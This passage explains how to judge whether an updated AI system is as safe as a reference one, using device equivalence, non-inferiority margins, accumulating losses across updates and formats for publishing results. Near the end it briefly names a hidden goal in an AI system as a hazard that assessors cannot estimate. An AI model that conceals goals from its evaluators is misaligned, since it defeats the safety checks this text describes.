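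In the United States, most medium-risk medical devices reach the market through a process called substantial equivalence. The manufacturer names a legally marketed device, the predicate, and shows that the new one has the same intended use. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate, and that the difference doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. This test is useful for AI systems with different architectures. With C, the hospital has to ask whether the gate will block a dose that a patient needs, a question that doesn't arise for A. The hospital therefore shouldn't accept C as equivalent to A just because C causes no more overdoses.

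The weakness of this process is that the predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device, in a chain that can go back to devices sold before the law changed in 1976. DePuy's ASR XL, a metal hip implant, reached American patients by this route without a clinical trial. The company recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation.

The non-inferiority trial, used in drug research, is the most exact version of a reference test. Researchers use it when an effective treatment already exists and giving patients a placebo would be unethical. Before the trial, they choose a margin, the largest loss of benefit they would accept. Suppose the standard drug cures 80 percent of patients and the margin is 5 percentage points. If the new drug cures 79 percent, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from −4 to +2 points, it passes.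 If a smaller trial finds the same cure rate with an interval from −7 to +5, the drug fails, because it could be worse by more than the margin.

AI developers who say that a new model is "no worse" often mean only that they found no statistically significant difference. That is easy to achieve with a small test, which will miss most differences. In a non-inferiority trial, a developer with too little evidence fails instead.

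A test that misses dangerous orders can also help the developer. Suppose 2 percent of the reference system's orders are dangerous and 6 percent of the new system's are, and the new system is allowed to be at most 3 points worse. The new system should fail. But if the automated judge misses half of the dangerous orders from each system, the measured rates are 1 and 3 percent, and with enough orders the new system passes. The assessor should first check that the test can detect a deliberately worsened version of the reference system.

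### How small losses add up

Reference tests usually allow some loss, because no test can prove that two systems are exactly equal. If each accepted system becomes the reference for the next, the losses accumulate. Suppose each new system may cause 5 percent more harm than the last. If the first one harms H patients a year, the most that the rule allows after n steps is

H × 1.05ⁿ.

Since 1.05⁵ is about 1.28, five steps allow about 28 percent more harm. A hospital that began with 100 harmed patients a year could end up with 128, even though every system had passed. With monthly updates, harm could rise by about 80 percent in a year and more than double by the fifteenth update.

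This is the worst case, and many updates will make a system safer. But the margin may have to be much wider than 5 percent. If 4 in 10,000 of A's orders are dangerous and an update is equally safe, the developer would need about 16 million simulated orders for each version to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the update had not raised the rate by 5 percent. With 550,000 orders for each version, the developer could only expect to rule out a rise of about 27 percent. Five steps with a margin that wide could more than triple the harm.

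The simplest remedy is to keep the first system as a permanent reference. With a 5 percent margin, the hospital would never accept a system that harmed more than 105 patients a year, however many updates it installed. A stricter rule compares each new system with the safest one so far. If an update cut the number from 100 to 50, the next would be accepted only if it harmed at most 52.5. But the safest result may be partly due to luck, so the assessor should test that system again alongside the new one.

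The EU code partly guards against drift by also requiring developers to decide whether each model's risks are acceptable in absolute terms. However, one of its exemptions could still drift. Developers need not follow the code's security commitment, which covers theft of a model's weights, if the model is less capable than one that anybody can download. This makes some sense, because a thief could get a better model for free. But whenever someone releases a stronger downloadable model, the exemption extends to more capable models, whether or not the release was wise.

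### The case for ranking anyway

A buyer often has to choose among systems that have all passed. Suppose system A seriously harms 0.9 patients per 100,000 and system B harms 0.2, so both meet the hospital's limit of fewer than one. In 100 hospitals that each treat 50,000 patients a year, A would harm 45 patients a year and B would harm 10. If the assessor has good evidence for those figures but publishes only that both systems passed, some hospitals will buy A without knowing the difference.

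A bare pass also gives A's developer no reason to improve. The NRC offers a modest incentive, since an applicant whose estimated risk is far below the agency's target may be able to justify a simpler analysis. But that could leave the public with the least detailed figures for the safest plants.

Ratings that go beyond a legal minimum can change designs, as they have in car safety. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers, began rating how well cars protected the driver when only the front corner hit an obstacle. Manufacturers strengthened their cars in response. In 2016 the institute ran the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one would have earned a good rating. Manufacturers had improved protection for drivers, which the institute rated, much more than protection for front-seat passengers.

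Buyers will also compare systems whether or not an assessor helps them. Someone who knew only that the UK EPR had 31 issues and the AP1000 had 51 would probably rank the reactors by those numbers. When an assessor has better evidence, publishing it is safer than leaving readers to rely on a count that was never meant for comparison.

### Choosing what to publish

The right format depends on the decision the reader has to make and on how well the evidence separates the systems.

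| Format | When to use it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | The decision is whether to allow a system, and there is an agreed limit | Readers assume that all systems that pass are equally safe |
| Tiers | The evidence separates groups of systems but not the systems within each group | Two nearly equal systems fall on opposite sides of a boundary |
| Ranking | All the systems face the same claim and tests, and the order survives reasonable changes to scorers, weights and assumptions | Readers treat a small gap as important, or developers improve only what the tests measure |
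| Separate profiles | Systems do well on different hazards, or buyers have different priorities | Busy buyers ignore the details and choose by price or reputation |

Tiers should be wide compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. If an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three, tiers that span a factor of ten make more sense than tiers that span a factor of two. When a system's plausible range crosses a boundary, the assessor should list the system under both tiers.

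The hospital would do best to combine these approaches. It could first reject any system that exceeds its limit for serious harm, then ask for a profile of each remaining system by hazard. The assessor could call one system safer than another only where the evidence supports it, and leave the other pairs unranked. If nobody can estimate an important hazard, such as a hidden goal, the assessor should not issue a pass that appears to cover it.

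Every published result should name the version tested and expire when the developer changes the system. The developer could renew the result by showing that the new version is no less safe than either the version that first passed or the safest one since.
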